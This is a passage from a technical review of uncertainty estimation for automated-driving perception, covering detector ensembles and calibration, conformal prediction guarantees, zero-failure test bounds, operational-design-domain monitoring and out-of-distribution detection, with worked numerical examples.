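An ensemble helps only if at least one member finds the object. Yang and colleagues group overlapping boxes with the same label, take the highest score in the group and multiply it by the share of members that contributed. If one member out of five reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.9, the combined score is 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18. That is below the threshold of 0.3 in their calibration tests, so the system drops the detection, even though an engineer would want to see that the members disagreed four to one. The method also hides disagreement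 about the label. If three members label an object a pedestrian and two label it a bicycle, all with a score of 0.9, the system reports two objects with scores of 0.54 and 0.36, and neither score shows that all five members found something in the road.

### Ensembles against simple corrections

Yang and colleagues tested their detector on street scenes from Cityscapes, on the same scenes with simulated fog, and on everyday photographs. The ensemble had the best calibration on all three. In clear weather, the D-ECE was 11.8 percentage points for the ordinary detector, 10.9 with dropout and 9.8 for the ensemble. In fog with 150 metres of visibility, it was 17.1 for the ordinary detector and 12.1 for the ensemble. Even the ensemble was therefore slightly worse calibrated in fog than the ordinary detector was in clear weather. The short ODD for the city car would permit that fog.

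Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, reported a much less favourable result for ensembles. They tested one camera-based and one lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a set of crowded city scenes with ten types of object. They fitted corrections, with separate settings for each type of object, on 40 per cent of the validation data and tested on the rest, then repeated the test with artificial snow, fog, motion blur and other disturbances. The table gives the D-ECE in percentage points.

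| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Dropout, six runs | 9.5 | not tested | 16.5 | not tested |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1 | not tested | 16.0 | not tested |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

*Isotonic regression* fits a curve that converts each score into an observed frequency and never falls as the score rises. It did far better than the ensemble and added almost no computation at run time. Much of the gain came from fitting a separate curve for each type of object. With one curve for all types, the camera's error was still 7.5.

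Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the ensemble's failure on the merging step, which tends to combine neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. Merging also reduced the camera detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 38.3 to 33.2 per cent. The researchers discarded any detection that appeared in only one run, so the result again left out the strongest disagreement about whether an object exists. The two studies suggest that an ensemble's value for detection depends heavily on how engineers combine its outputs.

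The difference was even greater for position. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared how often the true position should fall within a stated interval with how often it did, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 50 means the intervals never contain it. For the camera, a predicted variance scored 4.4, and 1.7 after temperature scaling. The ensemble scored 28.9 and dropout 35.9. This comparison is probably a little unfair to the ensemble and dropout, because their estimates included only the spread between runs, which leaves out any noise that affects all runs equally.

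Simple corrections lose much of their benefit when conditions change. After isotonic regression, the camera's error in disturbed images was 7.4, not far below the uncorrected detector's 8.6 in normal images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a 2019 comparison of many methods by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution shift. Beemelmanns and colleagues adjust the correction according to how closely an object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. On disturbed images, this reduced the camera's error only from 7.4 to 7.2. It helped more when they trained and corrected the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

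### Can anyone separate the two parts?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods on image classification. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they took the twelve methods that allow it, split the entropy of each prediction into expected entropy and mutual information, and compared how the two ranked the images. The rank correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. An engineer who used mutual information to choose which images to collect more of would therefore get a similar list to one who used expected entropy.

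Some of the overlap is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and attribute the rest to the formulas. Evidential networks predicted their own mistakes better than most methods but classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when they were compared only with methods of similar accuracy.

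Real data rarely come with the true amount of aleatory or epistemic uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore took the inputs of 13 real data tables and generated the values to predict from random functions with known noise. This let them calculate the true uncertainties and compare the estimates of 17 methods with them on 312 tasks, each repeated ten times. The rank correlations between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatory uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods included a neural network combined with a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data), and the two worst included an evidential network.

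When Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible functions, the true aleatory and epistemic values had a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for the deep ensemble, 0.50 for dropout and 0.57 for the evidential network, so by this standard the ensemble did not mix up the two kinds of uncertainty at all. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than the earlier benchmark reported. But they tested only numerical predictions from tables, and the earlier study tested only image classification. Neither study tested a detector, but a car's detector does both kinds of task, so the newer result is more relevant to the position of a box and the older one to its label.

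Wizgall and colleagues also found a gap that affected every method. For numerical predictions, they define epistemic uncertainty at an input *x* as

Var[*f*(*x*)] + (E[*f*(*x*)] − *ŷ*)²,

where *f* ranges over the functions that are plausible given the data, and *ŷ* is the prediction. The second term is the prediction's own systematic error. All 17 methods followed the variance more closely than the sum, so they largely missed that error. *Position* (2025) reports the same for eight methods, and found that the systematic error was often larger than the estimated epistemic uncertainty and largely unrelated to it.

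This limits how far an engineer can trust the first row of the ensemble example. If three members are trained on the same images, and none of those images shows a person on an electric scooter, the members may all output 0.5 for such a person, or all output 0.05. The mutual information is zero in both cases, even though new training images would help. Larger networks may not solve this. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites work in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty shrank as the model grew, even when there was little training data.

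Some researchers doubt that a fixed boundary exists. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention, which fits what Gansch and Adee concluded from their two models of the planets. An engineer can accept this and still use the split for a fixed detector and fixed sensors, if it predicts which images are worth collecting.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a separate estimator for each part of the uncertainty instead of splitting one number. When they paired the ordinary network's entropy with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, the rank correlation between the two fell to 0.15. The distance was also the best of all the methods at recognising mildly corrupted images, but they had tuned it on corruptions of that same strength, and it no longer led when the corruption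 was one level stronger.

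## When do statistical guarantees on a learned component hold?

Ensembles and corrected scores have no guaranteed limit on how often they are wrong, and both got worse in fog, snow or blur. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides such a guarantee. It turns any trained model's output into a *prediction set*, a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a probability the engineers choose in advance. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the data that can easily fail on the road.

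### The 190th smallest score

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain step by step. Suppose the city car's detector estimates a pedestrian's distance *x̂* with a standard deviation *σ*, and the engineers want a range that contains the true distance *x* 95 per cent of the time. They set aside labelled examples that the detector did not see in training, and score how badly it did on each:

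*s* = |*x* − *x̂*| / *σ*.

They sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where *α* is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 examples and *α* = 0.05, 200 × 0.95 = 190, so they take the 190th smallest score. For a new image, they output every distance whose score would not exceed it. If the 190th score is 2.3 and the detector reports 24 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the range is 24 ± 4.6, or 19.4 to 28.6 metres. The near end is inside the car's 21-metre stopping distance, so the planner can't rule out a collision.

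The proof adds the new image's score, which the engineers can't see, to the 199 they already have. If the new image comes from the same source as the 199 examples and nothing distinguishes it from them, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The chance that it is among the lowest 190 is therefore 190/200, or 95 per cent. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the result does not require the model to be correct. A bad detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its ranges may be too wide to use.

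With fewer than 19 examples, the method gives no useful bound at 95 per cent. With 18, for instance, the formula gives rank 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the range is infinite.

For labels, the score can be 1 minus the network's output for the correct label. If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every label with an output of at least 0.2. An object with outputs of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "bicycle" and 0.10 for "vehicle" gets the set {pedestrian, bicycle}.

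### One draw of the calibration data

The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn, but they draw only one. With 199 examples, the true coverage of the finished rule follows a beta distribution with parameters 190 and 10. Its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, and the coverage is below 95 per cent in 46 per cent of draws. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) puts this share at about half for large samples.

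Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which reduces the standard deviation here to 0.7 points. Engineers can also choose a higher rank. If they take the 195th smallest of the 199 scores, the true coverage is at least 95 per cent in 97 per cent of draws. This is more useful for a safety argument because it limits the chance that the rule in the car has less than 95 per cent coverage.

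### Missed objects and false alarms

A street scene contains several objects, so engineers may prefer to limit the average share of pedestrians that the detector misses per image. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of this kind. Let *λ* be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, for example by accepting detections with lower scores, and let *R̂*(*λ*) be the average loss on *n* calibration images. If the loss can never exceed *B*, the engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

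(*n* · *R̂*(*λ*) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

Adding *B* amounts to assuming the largest possible loss on the next image. With 199 calibration images, *B* = 1 and *α* = 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. The expected loss on the next image is then at most 5 per cent. One test used everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object and a limit of 10 per cent. The average share of missed labels over 1,000 random splits was 9.96 per cent. All the photographs came from one collection, so exchangeability almost certainly held.

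The method requires that the most cautious setting keep the loss within the limit on every image. This is a serious restriction for a pedestrian detector, because no score threshold can recover a person for whom the network produces no box. The loss also must not increase as the system becomes more cautious. The share of missed pedestrians satisfies this, but the share of false alarms among accepted detections may not, because a stricter threshold can remove a correct detection and keep a wrong one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the risk can be almost as high as *B*, whatever limit the engineers chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this case.

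*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), an older method, already handles this by treating every candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The engineers list the candidates in advance, starting with the most promising. For each one they compute a p-value, which is small if the calibration results would be surprisingly good for a threshold whose true error rate exceeds *α*. They accept candidates in order until one has a p-value above *δ*, then reject that one and all later ones. With *δ* = 0.05 and p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.03, they can use either of the first two thresholds but not the fourth, because testing stops at the third.

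Because the engineers stop early, they can accept a bad threshold only if they accept the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. The chosen threshold therefore keeps the error rate at or below *α* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution.

### Rain in 5 per cent of frames

Suppose it rains in 5 per cent of the calibration frames, and the detector's ranges contain the true distance in every dry frame and in no rainy one. The overall coverage is still 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 per cent, as guaranteed. Rare kinds of object present the same problem. If pedestrians make up 5 per cent of objects, the sets could be wrong for every pedestrian and overall coverage could still be 95 per cent.

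*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that, without assumptions about the distribution, useful coverage for each individual input is impossible. Engineers can still get a guarantee for each of a few groups by calibrating separately in each. If one group is rainy frames, they need at least 19 of them for a finite range at 95 per cent, and 199 or more for a reasonably stable one. Getting 199 rainy frames by random collection requires about 4,000 frames in total, so it is more efficient to record in the rain deliberately.

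This works for a handful of conditions, but an operational design domain with ten attributes has about a million combinations, and covering them would take about 20 million frames even at 19 per combination. The car also has to identify which group applies. It can measure rain, with some errors, but it can't observe an object's true label. Engineers therefore set a separate threshold for each label, using only calibration objects with that true label, and include in the prediction set every label that passes its threshold.

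### Reweighting the old examples

If the company moves the car to a city where it rains in 30 per cent of frames, coverage in the extreme example above falls from 95 to 70 per cent.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can correct for it by weighting each calibration example by its kind's new frequency divided by its old one. Rainy frames get a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and dry ones 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the old scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of the original test data but 82.2 per cent after an artificial shift. Weighting raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8 per cent, using weights the team knew exactly because they had created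 the shift.

Weighting makes the calibration data worth less. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

*n*′ = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ².

For 1,000 frames, 50 of them rainy, this gives about 430. Engineers need still more calibration data if they want 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence in the one rule they deploy. Pournaderi calculates that if a shift makes some inputs up to four times as common, a simple inequality requires at least 9,600 calibration examples to give a usable set, and a sharper one requires at least 1,100.

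He also considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05 per cent of the calibration data but 1 per cent of the inputs in use. His sharper analysis shows that handling such a shift takes much less data than its largest weight, about 21, would suggest. This result concerns average coverage, however, and a rule with 95 per cent coverage could still miss every member of the subgroup.

For camera images, the true weights are unknown, so engineers have to estimate them from many unlabelled images of the new conditions. They can't weight kinds of input that never occurred in the calibration data. The relation between input and answer must also stay the same. If a mechanic remounts the camera at a slightly different angle, the same picture corresponds to a different distance, and no weighting of the old examples corrects that. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*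 (2026) states explicitly that the model must stay fixed too, so engineers who retrain the detector need to calibrate it again.

A more general result limits the loss of coverage when data drift in an unknown way. If the calibration examples have normalised weights *w̃*ᵢ and each comes from a distribution at distance *ε*ᵢ from the new one (0 for identical, 1 for no overlap), coverage is at least

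1 − *α* − 2 Σ *w̃*ᵢ *ε*ᵢ.

With equal weights and a distance of 0.02 for every example, the guaranteed coverage falls from the 95 per cent target to about 91 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates concede that the distances are never known exactly in advance, so the formula is mainly useful as a reason to favour recent data. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists weather, lighting and sensor changes among the likely violations in driving, and reports an example from testing a detector on CODA, a different driving data set from the one used in training.

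### 299 tests without an error

Since a guarantee from dry weather doesn't carry over to rain, engineers need to know how much rain data would be enough for a direct test. The most favourable case, a test without a single error, gives a minimum. If the true error rate is *α*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. Engineers who want to conclude from a perfect record that the rate is below *α*, with at most a chance *δ* of being wrong, need (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *α*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the *zero-failure bound*:

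*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*).

For an error rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 tests. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra tests, since halving *δ* to 0.025 only raises the number from 299 to 368. If one error occurs during testing, the number needed at 95 per cent confidence rises from 299 to 473.

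Statistical guarantees of this kind require independent tests, but consecutive video frames are not independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 299 images in about ten seconds, all of the same street. If the detector makes no errors on them, that result provides little evidence about its performance on other streets.

What engineers can claim also depends on whether they calibrate on single frames or whole encounters. A range that is right in 95 per cent of frames may be wrong at some point in most encounters with a pedestrian. Engineers can instead treat each encounter as one example and score it by its largest error. If they calibrate on 199 encounters, the ranges will be right throughout a new encounter with 95 per cent probability. This method gives wider ranges and needs far more recording.

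### Moving a lidar threshold

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition performs in another. They trained two ensembles of four networks each to find cars in lidar data, one on KITTI and one on nuScenes, and kept a detection only if at least three networks in the ensemble contributed to it. They measured a detection's uncertainty either by how little the networks' boxes overlapped or by how low their average confidence was. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold, so the planner never receives it.

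The performance target was a limit on the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. Before computing any outcomes, Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, and exploratory limits of 5 and 10 per cent. They selected thresholds in one condition with *Learn then Test* and applied them unchanged in another, in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two data sets with their detectors. The target was met in the new condition if a 95 per cent confidence interval for this share lay entirely below the limit, and not met if the interval lay entirely above it. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

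No threshold passed the selection at the two strictest limits. The other three limits gave 240 outcomes across both uncertainty measures and five random splits of the data. The data were enough to settle 168 of these outcomes when Patel and Jung treated each frame as independent, but only five when they treated each recorded sequence as one unit. All five were successes on nuScenes at the 10 per cent limit.

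Counting sequences is more defensible than counting frames, because consecutive nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars. At the 1 per cent limit, it takes at least 299 sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, but the nuScenes validation set has 150 and KITTI's has 45. If sequences are counted, the study does not show whether a threshold stays within the 1 per cent limit in a new condition.

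The frame-level results are weaker evidence, but they show how a threshold can fail. The table gives the transfers that Patel and Jung examined most closely. The separation score (AUROC) measures how well the uncertainty distinguishes correct from wrong detections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of detections that are wrong before the threshold removes any.

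| Transfer | Separation score | Wrong detections |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the average share of wrong acceptances rose from 0.09 to 0.17 with a threshold chosen for a limit of 0.1, although the separation score did not fall. This is partly because the score does not depend on how common wrong detections are. Suppose a threshold rejects 90 per cent of wrong detections and 20 per cent of correct ones in any weather. If 33 per cent of 1,000 detections are wrong, it accepts 33 wrong and 536 correct ones, so 5.8 per cent of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 per cent are wrong, it accepts 42 wrong and 464 correct ones, and the share rises to 8.3 per cent. The wrong detections in rain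 were also spread differently over the frames, which affects the average because each frame has equal weight. A frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 100 per cent.

The uncertainty values shifted between the data sets. Correct detections had a median box disagreement of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong detections there, compared with 8 per cent on nuScenes. This was the only transfer that failed to meet the 1 per cent limit in all five divisions of the data. However, the two data sets had separately trained detectors, so the result doesn't show what would happen to one detector in a new city.

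Thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit after a transfer kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the condition where they were used kept a median of at most 33 per cent, so the transfer was not the main cause of the loss. A frame with no accepted detections counts as free of errors, so a system that rejected everything would meet any limit. On nuScenes, the ensemble found only 40 per cent of the labelled cars before the threshold removed any detections.

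Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time, which may explain some of the poor performance. The rain results come from 24 daytime scenes that also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the extra errors. Splitting the data by whole sequences while still counting frames produced the same clear failures, which suggests that near-identical frames on both sides of the split did not cause them.

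### Guarantees as evidence

Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition is evidence about a potential triggering condition only after a test under that condition. They want engineers to report the share of correct detections kept and the number of independent sequences along with the result. They also call for a second target on missed objects, since missing a real car may be worse for planning than detecting a false one. This seems right and would have immediately exposed the weakness of the 1 per cent results.

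A guarantee used this way can replace some doubtful assumptions. Pai's requirement for the network that looks for no-entry signs assumed that successive images were independent. Testing whole approaches avoids that assumption. By the zero-failure bound, 14,978 independent approaches without a miss would support his limit of 2 misses in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, however much the images within an approach depend on one another. The approaches would have to represent the airports, light and weather in which the aircraft will taxi.

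A safety argument usually needs many such results, and each could be wrong. If engineers test 20 conditions and want 95 per cent confidence in all the results together, they can divide *δ* by 20. The minimum for a 1 per cent limit then rises from 299 to 597 independent units per condition, or 11,940 in total. Recording that many is a large but feasible task for conditions that engineers can list in advance, such as rain, dusk and distance. The recordings provide no evidence about anything they leave out. If "scooter rider" is also missing from the detector's list of labels, no prediction set can contain the right answer, however cautious the threshold.

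## How does a system notice conditions it was not designed for?

Statistical guarantees on a learned component hold only in conditions like those in which engineers calibrated it, so a vehicle has to detect when conditions change. The vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) defines where it may drive, but the ODD does not exactly match the conditions covered by the detector's training data, as some examples for the city car show.

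| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | a pedestrian crossing a mapped street on a clear day | a sofa lying on a mapped street on a clear day |
| **Outside the ODD** | an unmapped street that looks like the ones in the training images | a snowstorm after dark |

An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions. It should stop the car from entering the unmapped street, but it won't detect the sofa, because the street, weather and light are all permitted. An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data, so it may flag the sofa. It is unlikely to flag the unmapped street, which can look like the streets in that data.

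Conditions in which a system is not allowed to operate can make up a large part of its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64 per cent) came from positions inside the ODD. The team removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the network and any detector based on the same images would have treated the forbidden positions as normal.

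Familiar, permitted conditions aren't always safe either. Hodge, Paterson and Habli point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that a traffic-sign detector may fail to learn a sign because of the settings engineers chose for its training. Dario and colleagues therefore add a third monitor, which checks for signs of error inside the network.

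### Rain at the limit

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether current conditions, as measured by a vehicle's sensors, satisfy its ODD specification. The runway monitor does this with simple ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and its roll angle must not exceed 10 degrees. Engineers can inspect and certify rules like these, but the rules can only cover attributes that the system measures. The runway ODD also requires clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the data set contained no weather information.

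A measurement near a limit may not show whether the limit has been exceeded. Suppose the city car's ODD permits rain up to 2.5 mm per hour, and its rain sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm per hour. If engineers set the alarm at 2.5, the sensor misses about half the cases of rain just over the limit. To catch 95 per cent of them, they need a margin of 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82, so they set the alarm at 1.68. The car then raises an alarm half the time in rain of 1.68 mm per hour, which the ODD permits.

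Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation and allows an alarm threshold of 2.09. But if each reading takes 10 seconds, the car, at 50 km/h, travels about 550 metres before it has all four.

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) write in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* that the limits themselves are also uncertain, because an ODD rests on assumptions that may be wrong. They conclude that a vehicle must estimate how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them. If the limit is 2.5 mm of rain per hour, and rainfall has reached 2 mm per hour and is rising by 0.1 mm per hour each minute, the car has about five minutes to find somewhere to stop. With that much warning, it can also restrict its operation early, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes.

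To make such predictions, the vehicle needs what Nolte and colleagues call a *self-representation*, a set of explicit models of its own shape, dynamics and capabilities. They argue that even a vehicle with a backup for every part would need most of these models, because backups compensate for failures and don't keep the vehicle inside its ODD. The models also help it choose actions. A car that has lost its rear sensors should not change lanes, but it may still be able to drive straight across a junction. In their notation, the admissible actions are

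*A*_adm = *A*_env ∩ *A*_int,

where *A*_env contains the actions that the surroundings allow and *A*_int those that the vehicle's own condition allows. Such decisions can take seconds, so Nolte and colleagues suggest that a separate fallback layer may have to handle critical errors.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each image or pixel is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest methods treat an input as unfamiliar when the network's highest label score is low. This takes almost no extra computation, but it fails when the network gives a high label score to an input unlike anything in its training data.

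Distance methods look at the features, the numbers that the network computes from an image before it chooses a label. The Mahalanobis distance *d* compares a new image's features *z* with their average *μ* in the training data:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose the two features are an object's height and width, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.8. An object 2 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An object 2 above average in height and 2 below in width has a distance of 6.3. The second distance is larger because tall objects in the training data are usually wide too.

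Density methods estimate how common such features were in training. If *m* features follow a single normal distribution, the density *p* depends directly on the distance:

ln *p* = −½ (*d*² + *m* ln 2π + ln |Σ|).

The detector PixOOD fits a separate distribution for each of 19 classes, such as road or car, and flags a patch of the image if it doesn't plausibly belong to any of them. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the detector for vehicle computers.

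Reconstruction methods train a second network to compress and rebuild normal images. That network should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image contains one. De Martino and colleagues note that complex or repetitive textures can cause false alarms.

Dario and colleagues count any of these methods that use a network's outputs or internal features as error monitors rather than out-of-distribution detectors, because an odd output or feature may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. Their own out-of-distribution monitor uses only the image. It measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags values at the extremes of the training data. It can detect fog or a noisy camera, but a sofa in a street scene would hardly change the values for the whole image.

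### Monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 synthetic landing images, and the network got 20.2 per cent of them wrong. The percentages below follow from their published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 22.8% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| Signals inside the network | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48.0% |

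Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other and together catch about half the errors, though they consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. The monitors reject 40.8 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would catch about 40.8 per cent of the errors, so the monitors add only about seven percentage points, most of which come from the monitor inside the network. The ODD monitor is still useful because it enforces limits whether or not the network makes a mistake.

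The image-property monitor worked well on some kinds of artificially degraded images and badly on others. It rejected almost every image with even light noise. With medium frosted blur, the network got 39 per cent of the images wrong, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors.

### False alarms at 95 per cent detection

Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a detector by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because a requirement such as "robust" can't be tested. Many benchmarks use a detection rate of 95 per cent.

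Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues recorded street scenes in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness for *DriveOSS* (2026). They trained networks on lidar data without unusual objects, then tested them on scenes with objects such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on LostAndFound, a set of road images with small obstacles, and on railway scenes with artificial obstacles. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares seven methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road images.

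| Test | Normal points or pixels flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|
| DriveOSS, best method | 32.7% |
| DriveOSS, scores from ordinary networks' outputs | 45.9% to 100% |
| LostAndFound, road and pavement only | 1.8% |
| LostAndFound, whole image | 70.5% |
| Railway scenes, best result | 29.8% |
| RoadAnomaly, seven methods | 2.1% to 61.6% |

The two LostAndFound results come from the same detector and the same images. Most of this detector's false alarms fall outside the road and pavement, and the standard test ignores that area. A car could ignore it too, but it would have to find the edges of the road and pavement itself, whereas the test uses human labels.

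Output scores were sometimes worse than chance at separating known from unknown objects. For one network in DriveOSS, the highest label score had an AUROC of 0.26, where 0.5 is chance, which means the network tended to give higher scores to the unknown objects.

These rates count pixels or lidar points, so they don't measure how often a car would raise an alarm. Large, close objects contribute the most pixels, so a detector can find 95 per cent of the unusual pixels while missing several small objects completely. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that methods which judge each pixel separately produce many false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects.

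### 526 false alarms for each true one

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because novel conditions are rare. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 shows something novel, and a detector flags 95 per cent of novel frames and 5 per cent of normal ones. In 10,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones (9,999 × 0.05), or about 526 false alarms for each true one. At 30 frames a second, that is about 1.5 false alarms every second. To have no more false alarms than true ones, the detector could flag at most about one normal frame in 10,500.

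Waiting for several alarms in a row helps if the errors are independent. Requiring three reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent and the detection rate to 0.95³ = 86 per cent, which leaves about 1.5 false alarms for each true one. But the same shadow or manhole cover may trigger a false alarm in every frame. If a false alarm has a 0.8 probability of recurring in the next frame, three in a row occur in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent of normal frames, which leaves more than 300 false alarms for each true one.

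The effect is also visible in DriveOSS, where unknown objects account for a very small share of the lidar points. Yan and colleagues set the best method's threshold on one group of scenes and applied it to another. Of all the points that the method flagged or that belonged to unknown objects, only 1.07 per cent met both conditions.

### Novelties nobody has thought of

Developers can't make a system recognise novel conditions just by collecting more normal data, because normal data do not show where normality ends. Suppose the training data contain vehicles 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 metres wide. Without further assumptions, those data do not determine whether a width of 1.85 metres is normal or novel.

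*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved several impossibility results of this kind, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended them. The later paper showed that even if normal and novel inputs never overlap, no method that learns only from normal examples works for every possible pair of normal and novel data, no matter how many examples it uses.

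Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions, such as that every novel input lies more than a known distance *τ* from every normal one. A detector can then accept everything within *τ* of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all normal inputs. With *τ* = 0.1 metres, a detector trained on the three vehicles above would accept every width from 1.6 to 2.0 metres. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like this. Such separation is not guaranteed in traffic, where a person on an electric scooter can look very much like a person standing still.

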